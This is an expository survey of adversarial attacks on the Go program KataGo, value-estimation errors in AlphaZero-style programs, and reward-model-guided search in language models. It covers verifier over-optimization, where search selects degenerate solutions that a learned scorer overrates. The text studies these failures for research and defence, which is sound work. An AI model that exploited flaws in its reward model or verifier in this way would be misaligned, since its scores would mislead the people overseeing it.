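KataGo, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary's search used KataGo's policy network to choose KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero's search would have modeled the opponent as a copy of itself. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started with random play against early versions of KataGo, then faced later versions and deeper KataGo searches as it began to win.

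The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, a player got no points for territory that still contained the opponent's stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory and induced KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

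They repeated the training against this corrected version and got a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It also beats the uncorrected version:

| KataGo's search for each move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 50 | 72% |

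When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs. Yet for most of a typical game against it, KataGo's value network puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat anyone.

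KataGo's search uses the exact rules, so in principle it could find the capture. But the value network misevaluates the ring in the positions leading up to it, so the search doesn't explore the capture until it is close. Self-play had not corrected this error because both sides use the same network, and neither is likely to exploit a mistake they share.

The falling win rates fit Gwern's claim that search corrects errors in the long run. However, the last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance. The program plays according to its mistaken estimate at any search budget people use, as Turner's account implies. Wang and colleagues concluded that search makes a program more robust but will not be enough by itself.

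### Attempts to repair the evaluation

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the repaired KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

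Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer, along with two of their own. One of these put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. The other replaced the convolutional network, which looks for local patterns of stones, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution might be to blame, because a network could learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. For each defence, Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers:

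| Defence | New attack | Positions searched by the defender | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Offer of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
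| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the attack with two stones, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two of its stones, as if it could then capture one in return. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that was effectively dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

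Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on but failed against new ones. A person who understands the ring attack can see that a larger ring, or one with a different group inside it, poses the same danger, but KataGo's network seems to have learned the variations separately. The transformer results rule out convolution as the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots. They suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or against a population of different opponents. In their nine-round procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks they could include.

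More search weakened some of these attacks much more than others. One attack's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions, while another attack still won more than half its games against a defender that searched 65,536 positions. More search may therefore correct one error but not another that looks much the same to a person.

### Policy and value compared with perfect play

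An adversary looks for the worst cases, so researchers have measured the networks' general accuracy on games and puzzles in which a computer can calculate the right answer. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained small AlphaZero networks on tic-tac-toe, a 4 by 4 version of it, and Connect Four, in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four.

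The program quickly learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly when it used search. The researchers compared its value estimates with the true value of every legal position. In about 4% of positions, the squared error was above 3, where 4 is the maximum, so the network rated won positions as almost certainly lost or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions, the policy output chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss function allows such contradictions because it has no term that penalizes disagreement between the two outputs.

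For the larger games, the researchers forced the program to play the move with the lowest probability, which took it into unfamiliar positions. After 100,000 such games, they found more than 10,000 badly misjudged endgame positions in 4 by 4 tic-tac-toe and more than 50,000 in Connect Four. These counts do not measure how common such errors are in normal play, where a program avoids its least likely moves.

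They also measured the contradictions with a KL divergence, comparing the search's policy with one that gives each move a probability proportional to e^v. This measure exaggerates the problem. If one of seven moves wins (v = 1) and the other six lose (v = −1), the second policy gives the winning move a probability of only 55%. A search that correctly gives that move 100% then has a divergence of 0.59, even though the search and the values agree completely. The average on the misjudged Connect Four positions was 0.975, so part of that figure may come from the formula.

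Grupen and colleagues reduced the errors by changing the training data. They had the program sometimes choose its move using the value network alone, and they added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions on which its estimates disagreed. On the misjudged positions, this reduced the value error by 55% in the 4 by 4 game and 45% in Connect Four. The policy and value outputs are thus separate approximations, each most reliable on positions like those seen in self-play. As long as the game stays close to such positions, search combines the two well enough to hide their errors.

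*Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the full-strength Go program KataGo on endgames, using an exact solver to identify the winning moves. The test included 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58.2% of these problems without search and 73.6% with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions from games that the solver had played out, it found one in 94.3% without search and 98.3% with 100 visits. When KataGo played on from these easier positions against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of the games.

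Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400. A weaker network improved steadily, though it still solved only about 60% of the hard problems. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined. In one position, a search of about 1,600 visits chose a winning move, but a longer search switched to a losing one. In another, the only winning move's share of visits rose and then fell, while a losing move with a low prior from the network ended up with nearly all the visits. KataGo's estimates for the winning and losing moves in these positions were nearly the same, so extra visits could not separate them. Earlier tests of Leela Chess Zero in endgames, which Husna and Müller cite, had also found cases where a small search replaced the network's correct move with a wrong one.

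These problems are decided by half a point and their solutions can run to dozens of moves, so they are much harder than ordinary endgames, and 22 is a small sample. One result supports Gwern. In positions with a single best local move, KataGo with 100 visits chose a winning move 97.6% of the time but the locally best move only 85% of the time. It often gave up a little value when this did not endanger the win, as a program that optimizes the game's outcome would.

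### When the training signal itself is wrong

In the tests so far, the value network was inaccurate where it had little data. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, describe a problem that remains even if the network fits its data perfectly. AlphaZero learns values from the results of its own games, so a lost position counts as won if the opponent fails to take advantage. In Connect Four games that their trained program played against itself, a solver judged 814 positions to be lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win from 117 of them (14.4%). During training, such results would teach the network to rate lost positions as won.

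They trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left corner loses. On a square board, the first player can win by leaving only the top row and left column and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other side. Nobody has found a comparably simple rule for rectangles in general. For each game, they played 60 games with the trained programs and checked every move against a solver:

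| Game | Perfect games | Moves that matched the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 78.5% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 0 of 60 | 60.9% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 0 of 60 | 47.4% |

In sample games on square boards, the program played a winning move whenever it had one, but on the rectangular boards its first move was always wrong.

The programs had very little training, 7,000 games for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four. Grupen and colleagues used 7.5 million games for Connect Four, over 500 times as many, and reported that their program converged on the expected first-player win. The test also counted some winning moves as mistakes, because the Connect Four solver ranks faster wins higher, while AlphaZero's reward is +1 for any win. But some mistakes did change the result. In one game printed in full in the paper, the first player opens in a side column, which turns a certain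 win into a certain loss.

Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training targets and changed nothing else. The program played all 60 games perfectly on the 10 by 11 Chomp board and 34 of 60 on the 9 by 10 board. It still played no perfect games in Connect Four, where 84.9% of its moves matched the solver's. On random positions from the 10 by 11 board, it found a best move only 83% of the time. The network could evidently represent far better play than it had learned from so few games of self-play, but the experiment does not show whether longer self-play would have closed the gap.

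Gwern's cache analogy is therefore inexact, because a cache normally stores correct results, while AlphaZero's network stores approximations from short searches and from games between fallible players. These approximations improve as the players improve, unless both players make the same mistake, as KataGo's did with ring-shaped groups of stones.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if a value network's estimates were right on average, the highest of them would tend to be too high, because choosing the maximum favours moves whose errors happen to be positive. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. If several moves have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest of 10 estimates is too high by about 1.5σ on average, and the highest of 100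 by about 2.5σ.

This does harm when some estimates are noisier than others, unless the moves really are equal. Suppose that a familiar move has a value of 0.50, which the network estimates exactly, and that ten unfamiliar moves each have a true value of 0.40, which it estimates with noise of σ = 0.10. The highest of the ten noisy estimates will be about 0.55 on average. A program that picks the move with the highest estimate will choose an unfamiliar one about 82% of the time, and lose 0.10 each time. With a hundred unfamiliar moves, it would choose one of them almost every time.

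Search can reduce the noise by averaging the estimates of many positions that follow each move. How much this helps depends on whether the errors in those positions are related. If every two of them have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates has a standard deviation of

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0 and 100 positions, the noise falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the program almost always picks the familiar move. With ρ = 0.5, the noise falls only to 0.071, and the program still picks an unfamiliar move about 56% of the time. Examining a million positions would hardly change that figure, because all the positions that follow the move share the remaining error. Besides averaging, a real search looks for the opponent's best replies, and these are subject to the same curse in the opposite direction. But it has the same difficulty with errors that persist along a whole line of play.

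A shared evaluation error is harmless when it affects all the available moves equally, as it did in TD-Gammon. If it affects everything after a particular move, it makes that move look better or worse than it is.

Deeper search corrects an overestimate when it reaches the end of the game or positions that the network judges correctly. This requires the refutation to be fairly close and its moves to have high enough priors for the search to try them. When the refutation is too far ahead, deeper search can make the program choose worse moves. The search gives most of its visits to the moves that score best, including those that lead to overrated positions, and as the number of visits grows, the priors do less to keep it on moves the network considers likely. This would explain why KataGo, in one of Husna and Müller's endgames, eventually gave nearly all its visits to a losing move that its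 network had considered unlikely. An opponent who studies the program makes the problem worse than the optimizer's curse alone would, because they can steer the game towards the largest errors.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to do this more strongly the noisier the estimate is. If true values vary around an average m with standard deviation s, the corrected estimate is

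m + s²/(s² + σ²) · (estimate − m).

When the noise is as large as the real variation between moves, this correction halves an estimate's distance from the average. It works only if the program has a roughly accurate estimate of σ for each position. With KataGo's rings, the value network was wrong with more than 99% confidence, so nothing in its estimate showed that it needed correcting.

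## Search guided by reward models in language models, 2021–2026

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one and adds it to the text. In Go terms, this is a policy playing without search. If the model makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation, the rest of the solution usually builds on it. Since 2021, researchers have tried to help language models as DeepMind helped AlphaGo's policy network, by adding a learned score and a search that compares continuations. KataGo's search could not always correct a faulty value network, even with exact rules, and a search over text has far fewer chances to do so.

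### From board positions to text

Most of these systems have the same few parts, according to a survey published in August 2026 by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. The parts correspond to AlphaZero's:

| Part | AlphaZero in Go | Search over text |
|---|---|---|
| State | The position on the board | The problem and the text written so far |
| Action | A legal move | The next token, or the next step of the reasoning |
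| Effect of an action | Given by the rules | The new text joins the old |
| Prior | The policy network | The language model |
| Value | The value network | A verifier or process reward model |
| End | A certain win or loss | A finished answer, usually of unknown correctness |

AlphaZero can list every legal move and assign each one a prior probability. A language model chooses each token from roughly 100,000 options, so a 20-token step has too many possible wordings to list. A search program therefore usually has the model write a few candidates for the next step and compares only those. If the model writes the crucial step once in 1,000 attempts, a search that samples four candidates has a 0.4% chance of considering it.

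Adding a line to a text always leads to a known next state, but no rule excludes false lines. The end of a text is also less informative than the end of a Go game. When a language model finishes a problem with no supplied answer, the program has only another model's judgement of the result, so Gwern's argument about unlimited search fails for most text. The argument still holds where a program can check the result, as with formal proofs or, less reliably, with tests for computer code.

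### Scoring answers and steps

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had a language model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems and trained a second model to predict which solutions reached the right answer. Given a new problem, the program sampled many solutions and returned the one with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

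Researchers now call such a verifier an outcome reward model. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps as well. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two as

p = ORM(q, x) and p(t) = PRM(q, x(1), …, x(t−1); x(t)),

where q is the question, x is a complete solution and x(t) is its step number t. The first number is the probability that the final answer is right. The second is the probability that step t is correct, given the steps before it.

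A reasoning step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer, as when it only restates the problem. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that a model trained to judge correctness may therefore miss what matters for search, which is whether an unfinished solution is likely to reach the right answer. One way to estimate this is to have the language model finish the solution many times from a given step. If 7 out of 10 attempts reach the known answer, the training target for that step is 0.7. A model trained on such targets is, like AlphaGo's, a value function for one particular policy. Researchers use the name "process reward model" both for these models and for those trained to judge whether each step is correct.

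### From best-of-n to beam search

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model's score. The language model generates n complete solutions independently, and the program returns the one with the highest score. A weighted version adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Majority voting needs no reward model, since it returns the most common answer.

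These methods spend as much computation on a solution that went wrong in its first line as on a good one. Beam search instead drops weak solutions early. In the version that Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, the language model samples N first steps, a process reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best N/M. The language model then samples M continuations of each, which brings the number back to N, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

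Take a problem from the data that OpenAI used to train a process reward model. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? With N = 4 and M = 2, and with scores invented for the example, the search might run as follows:

| Round | Continues | Proposed step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | A: Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.90 | Yes |
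| 1 | – | B: Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 7 − 3x | 0.15 | No |
| 1 | – | C: Call the denominator d, so the numerator is (d + 7)/3 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 1 | – | D: The numerator must be 2 | 0.20 | No |
| 2 | A | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | A | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.30 | No |
| 2 | C | (d + 7)/3 = 2d/5, so 5d + 35 = 6d | 0.85 | Yes |
| 2 | C | (d + 7)/3 = 2d/5, so 5d + 7 = 6d | 0.25 | No |

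In the third round, suppose the first surviving line leads to two solutions, x = 14 with a score of 0.98 and x = −14 with a score of 0.05. The second line also leads to two solutions. One finds d = 35 and therefore a numerator of 14, with a score of 0.92, and the other gives 35 as the answer, with a score of 0.40. Weighted selection adds the scores for each answer and returns 14, which has the highest total, 1.90. The fraction is 14/35, which equals 2/5.

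If the reward model had missed the error in 5x = 6x − 7 and scored that line 0.97, the program would have kept it and dropped the correct line that starts from C. The next step, x = 7, follows correctly from the wrong line, so a model that scores each step given the earlier ones would have no basis for scoring it low. A person could catch this error by substituting 7 into the original problem, which gives 7/14 instead of 2/5, but many problems have no such check.

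### Tree search over thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, prompted one language model both to propose steps, called thoughts, and to evaluate them. The search either keeps the few best partial solutions at each level or follows one partial solution at a time, backing up when the model rates it hopeless. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles when it wrote a single chain of thought, and 74% with a tree search that kept five partial solutions at each level.

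Generating a single chain of reasoning takes far less computation than searching a tree. When Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chains for each puzzle, at least one was correct for 49% of the puzzles, so much of tree search's gain over a single chain came from making more attempts. The Game of 24 also suits tree search because it takes only three steps and a model can often predict whether the remaining numbers could still make 24.

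Xidong Feng, Ziyu Wan and colleagues came closer to AlphaZero's method in *Alphazero-like Tree-Search Can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023). They replaced the prompted judgements with a trained value function, which allowed much deeper trees, and ran Monte Carlo tree search with the language model as the prior. They also trained the language model on the solutions the search found, which is expert iteration applied to text. Later systems differ in what a node contains. In some of those that Wei and colleagues survey, each node is a complete solution and each branch leads to a rewritten version of it.

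### Process against outcome supervision

In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that training reward models on individual steps or on final answers led to similar results in grade-school mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The same fixed version of GPT-4 wrote all the solutions, so the experiment measured only how well each reward model chose among them.

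The process reward model rates a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps is correct. When it chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, 78.2% of its choices were right on 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions for secondary-school students. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the lead of the process model widened as the number of solutions grew. Recent examination questions, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, gave a similar result with 100 solutions for each:

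| Examination | Questions | Outcome model | Process model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

The outcome model did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and better only on the harder AMC competitions, where the most common answer is often wrong.

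This comparison was uneven because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, with about ten times as many for the outcome model. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. Step labels still gave better results at every amount of data. Part of the advantage came from solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer marks as correct. Outcome supervision improved noticeably when the large model judged whole solutions and rejected these, but it still did worse than step labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the rest of the advantage to more precise feedback, because step labels show where a solution went wrong, not just that it did. They think this also explains Uesato's result, since in their own tests a small number of step labels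 worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

### When extra computation beats a larger model

Snell and colleagues, at Berkeley and Google DeepMind, studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation on a problem. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on the same 500 MATH problems. A process reward model trained on OpenAI's human labels was easy to exploit, probably because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions and they looked different from PaLM's. The team trained another reward model by completing PaLM's own solutions many times from each step.

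They then compared weighted best-of-n, beam search and lookahead search, which generates up to three further steps before scoring the current one. Lookahead search is roughly Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration. Each method had the same budget of up to 256 sampled solutions per problem, including lookahead's extra steps. Beam search was clearly best at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse than best-of-n. Lookahead was generally the worst.

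Results varied widely around the averages, depending on how hard the problem was. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often PaLM solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search did worse as it used more computation. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method helped much. Choosing the best method for each level nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, for instance with 16 solutions instead of 64. They did not count the 2,048 solutions they had sampled for each problem to measure its difficulty.

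They also trained the model to revise its own answers in sequence. This worked better than independent attempts on easy problems, where a first attempt is often nearly right. Harder problems needed a mix of new attempts and revisions. Without a verifier or a vote to pick from the sequence, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones.

Their last experiment compared the small model plus search with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and writing takes about 2. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use the same total computation by multiplying its writing by

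M + 3 · (M − 1) / R,

where R is the number of tokens that people will have the model write over its lifetime, divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model can write 258 times as much for each question. With R = 22, it can write only 16 times as much, because heavy use spreads the cost of training the larger model over many more answers. Jones had found the same dependence on use in Hex.

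With light use, search on the small model generally won on easy and intermediate problems, while the larger model won on the hardest ones. Under heavy use, the larger model won on a wider range of problems. The comparison favours the small model in that the larger one did no search. The comparison also sorted problems by difficulty using true success rates, which a deployed system would have to estimate.

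Later work reported that search could make up for larger gaps in model size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on MATH problems when it used well-chosen search settings. The best settings depended on the language model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem, so a developer would have to find them again for each new system.

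### Tree search at equal budgets

By 2026 the case for full tree search on text was still mixed. Wei and colleagues find that studies of mathematics and programming routinely report gains of 10–40% over taking the model's single most likely answer, and that gains are usually marginal on open-ended writing, where nobody can verify the result. But a single answer is a weak baseline, and DeepSeek reported that it had failed to make tree search work while developing its reasoning model R1. Wei and colleagues also complain that studies count computation differently. They propose reporting, for each problem, roughly

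2 · P(policy) · T(policy) + 2 · P(evaluator) · T(evaluator) + cost of other checks,

where P is the number of parameters in a model and T the number of tokens it processes.

One of the fairer comparisons is *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, by Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026). Each method could write 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 tokens per problem and returned the finished answer that the same process reward model scored highest. Under these conditions repeated sampling is simply best-of-n. The tree search used a relative of AlphaZero's selection rule,

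W/m + c · P · √(ln m(parent) / m),

where W is the total score of all the nodes below a step and m is their number. The language model determines which steps exist by writing them, and the priors P come from the reward model's scores.

Miyamoto and colleagues thought that such a search wastes its last tokens on new branches that it has no time to finish. Their version computes ρ, the fraction of the budget that remains, and multiplies the exploration term by it. With 8,000 of 10,000 tokens spent, the bonus for neglected steps is a fifth of its usual size. The program also adds a growing bonus for depth and becomes less willing to open new branches. Averaged over the three budgets, the results were:

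| Model | Test | Repeated sampling | Ordinary tree search | Budget-aware tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | MATH, hardest level | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | AIME | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | MATH, hardest level | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | AIME | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3, 32B | MATH, hardest level | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3, 32B | AIME | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

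Ordinary tree search did worse than repeated sampling in five of the six rows, though often only slightly. The budget-aware version did best in all six, by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, supplied only 60 problems, so the smallest gain there amounts to about half a problem. The budget excluded the reward model's computation. Tree search calls that model after every step, while repeated sampling calls it only after every solution, so including this computation would probably shift the comparison towards sampling. Miyamoto and colleagues switched off Qwen3's long chains of thought, which would have used much of the budget, so their results may not apply to reasoning models.

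On a physics test, ordinary tree search scored 23.7% against 14.7% for repeated sampling with the smaller Qwen model, and 32.6% against 24.0% with the larger. No suitable reward model existed for physics, so the researchers rated each step by completing the solution five times and comparing the results with the correct answer, which is possible only when the answer is already known. The result still suggests that in mathematics the reward model limited performance more than the search algorithm did.

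Tree search is also harder to speed up, because each simulation needs the results of earlier ones, while independent solutions can be generated in parallel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that majority voting over parallel solutions could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster than one longer chain of thought, even though the long chain used fewer tokens.

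In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) run several simulations at once. They count unfinished simulations as visits, which steers the others towards different branches. Their program also abandons a problem once every promising branch scores below a threshold. It multiplies the step scores, so a solution with steps rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.27, and no later step can raise it back above a threshold of 0.3. The slowest 1% of requests finished up to 2.83 times faster than with ordinary tree search.

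The results at fixed token budgets contradict Kim and colleagues' description of tree search as consistently more accurate than best-of-n. Their own experiments compare tree search with beam search. On 500 MATH problems, tree search solved 75.3% with Llama, compared with 72.9% for beam search, and 88.3% with Qwen, compared with 87.1%. It also generated fewer tokens. The faster version of tree search lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points on these problems. On a set of 40 competition problems, it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 7.5 points, or three problems.

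### Over-optimization of a learned score

Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that using a verifier to choose among more solutions improved accuracy only up to about 400 solutions per problem. Beyond that, accuracy fell because the larger sample contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. This is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure declines. It is more harmful than the optimizer's curse, which makes the winning score too high but does not necessarily make the choice worse.

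The KL divergence gives a measure of how hard a method pushes on the score. Rank all the answers a model might write by their scores, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n selects gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

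provided that no two answers tie. The distance from the prior is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It grows so slowly that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. The formula does not depend on what the score measures, so a useless score moves the output just as far as a good one.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens to quality along the way, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized answers against a small model, and checked them with the gold one. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

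R = d · (α − β · d), with d = √KL,

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, it runs:

| Samples n | KL in nats | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. The gold model was also a trained network, so the experiment measured how far one model departs from another and did not directly measure how far it departs from what people want.

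Step-by-step search can move further from the prior than best-of-n does with the same number of samples, because it selects again at every step. This would explain why the stronger optimizers degraded most in Snell's results. Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive lines that added nothing, and others had shrunk to one or two steps. The reward model scored both kinds highly, though neither is good mathematics. Lightman and colleagues saw a milder version of this on the easiest problems, where their outcome model, unlike their process model, did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew.

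Guided search harms results on easy problems first because most ordinary samples are already right, so selecting for unusually high scores brings little benefit and may replace a sound solution with a strange one. On hard problems, correct solutions are rare, and guidance can help even if the guide is imperfect. But wrong solutions can then make up a large share of those a verifier approves. Suppose a language model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a verifier approves every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. Only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 50%, of the approved solutions are correct. With a success rate of 30%, the figure would be 98%. Drawing more samples does not improve the odds of picking a correct solution from the approved ones unless the verifier can also rank them.

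The 2026 papers still report these problems. Wei and colleagues list several studies in which additional search lowered accuracy because the reward model predicted correctness poorly, and describe a persistent gap between learned process reward models and perfect verifiers. The reward model that Miyamoto and colleagues used gave nearly all steps a score close to 0 or 1. It could filter out bad steps but could hardly rank the rest, and tree search uses a reward model mainly for ranking.

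### Making verifiers harder to fool

One remedy is to train the verifier on its own mistakes. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave their labellers incorrect solutions that the current reward model rated highly, and retrained the model ten times as labels came in. In their smaller experiments, focusing on such solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. KataGo's developers similarly added ring positions to its training, but new attacks still succeeded. Lightman's reward model also still accepted some subtle errors, such as a count of favourable outcomes that was half the correct number.

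Another remedy is to search less. A program can use best-of-n on problems that look easy and save beam search for harder ones, as Snell's results suggest, or stop before the score has risen too far. Weighted selection also helps, because a single unusual solution with a high score has to outweigh many ordinary ones that agree. Wei and colleagues suggest adding formal constraints that rule out certain actions, since a search can exploit errors in a learned score but cannot choose an action that a rule forbids. Such rules are easier to write for a program that calls software tools than for an argument in prose.

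Verifiers can also analyse a solution before they score it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that writes out such an analysis. It was trained on only 3,200 solutions, each labelled right or wrong as a whole, yet it learned to locate errors in individual steps. It scored 77.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding such errors, well above earlier verifiers trained on far more outcome labels. This training avoids the expensive step labels that OpenAI had to buy. But ProcessBench uses a fixed set of solutions, whereas a search favours solutions that its verifier overrates, so a good score on the test does not settle how well the verifier would hold up in a search over thousands of attempts.

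## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, 2024–2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its accuracy in mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per problem, as AlphaZero's playing strength had. Many outsiders concluded that OpenAI had got tree search to work on text. Four months later DeepSeek showed that a much simpler method, with no search program and no value network, could produce a similar model. Researchers have since brought back learned values and explicit comparison, mostly as additions to the chain of thought.

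### Why people suspected that o1 was searching

OpenAI had encouraged the suspicion. In May 2024, its researcher Noam Brown gave a talk on the power of planning and search, based on his expert-level programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy, as Irpan (2024) recalled in *late o1 thoughts*. Sequoia Capital's interview with Brown and two colleagues, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, introduced o1 as the most general combination so far of language models and AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning. Outsiders could not check because OpenAI hid the tokens in o1's chain of thought, though it charged for them, as Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

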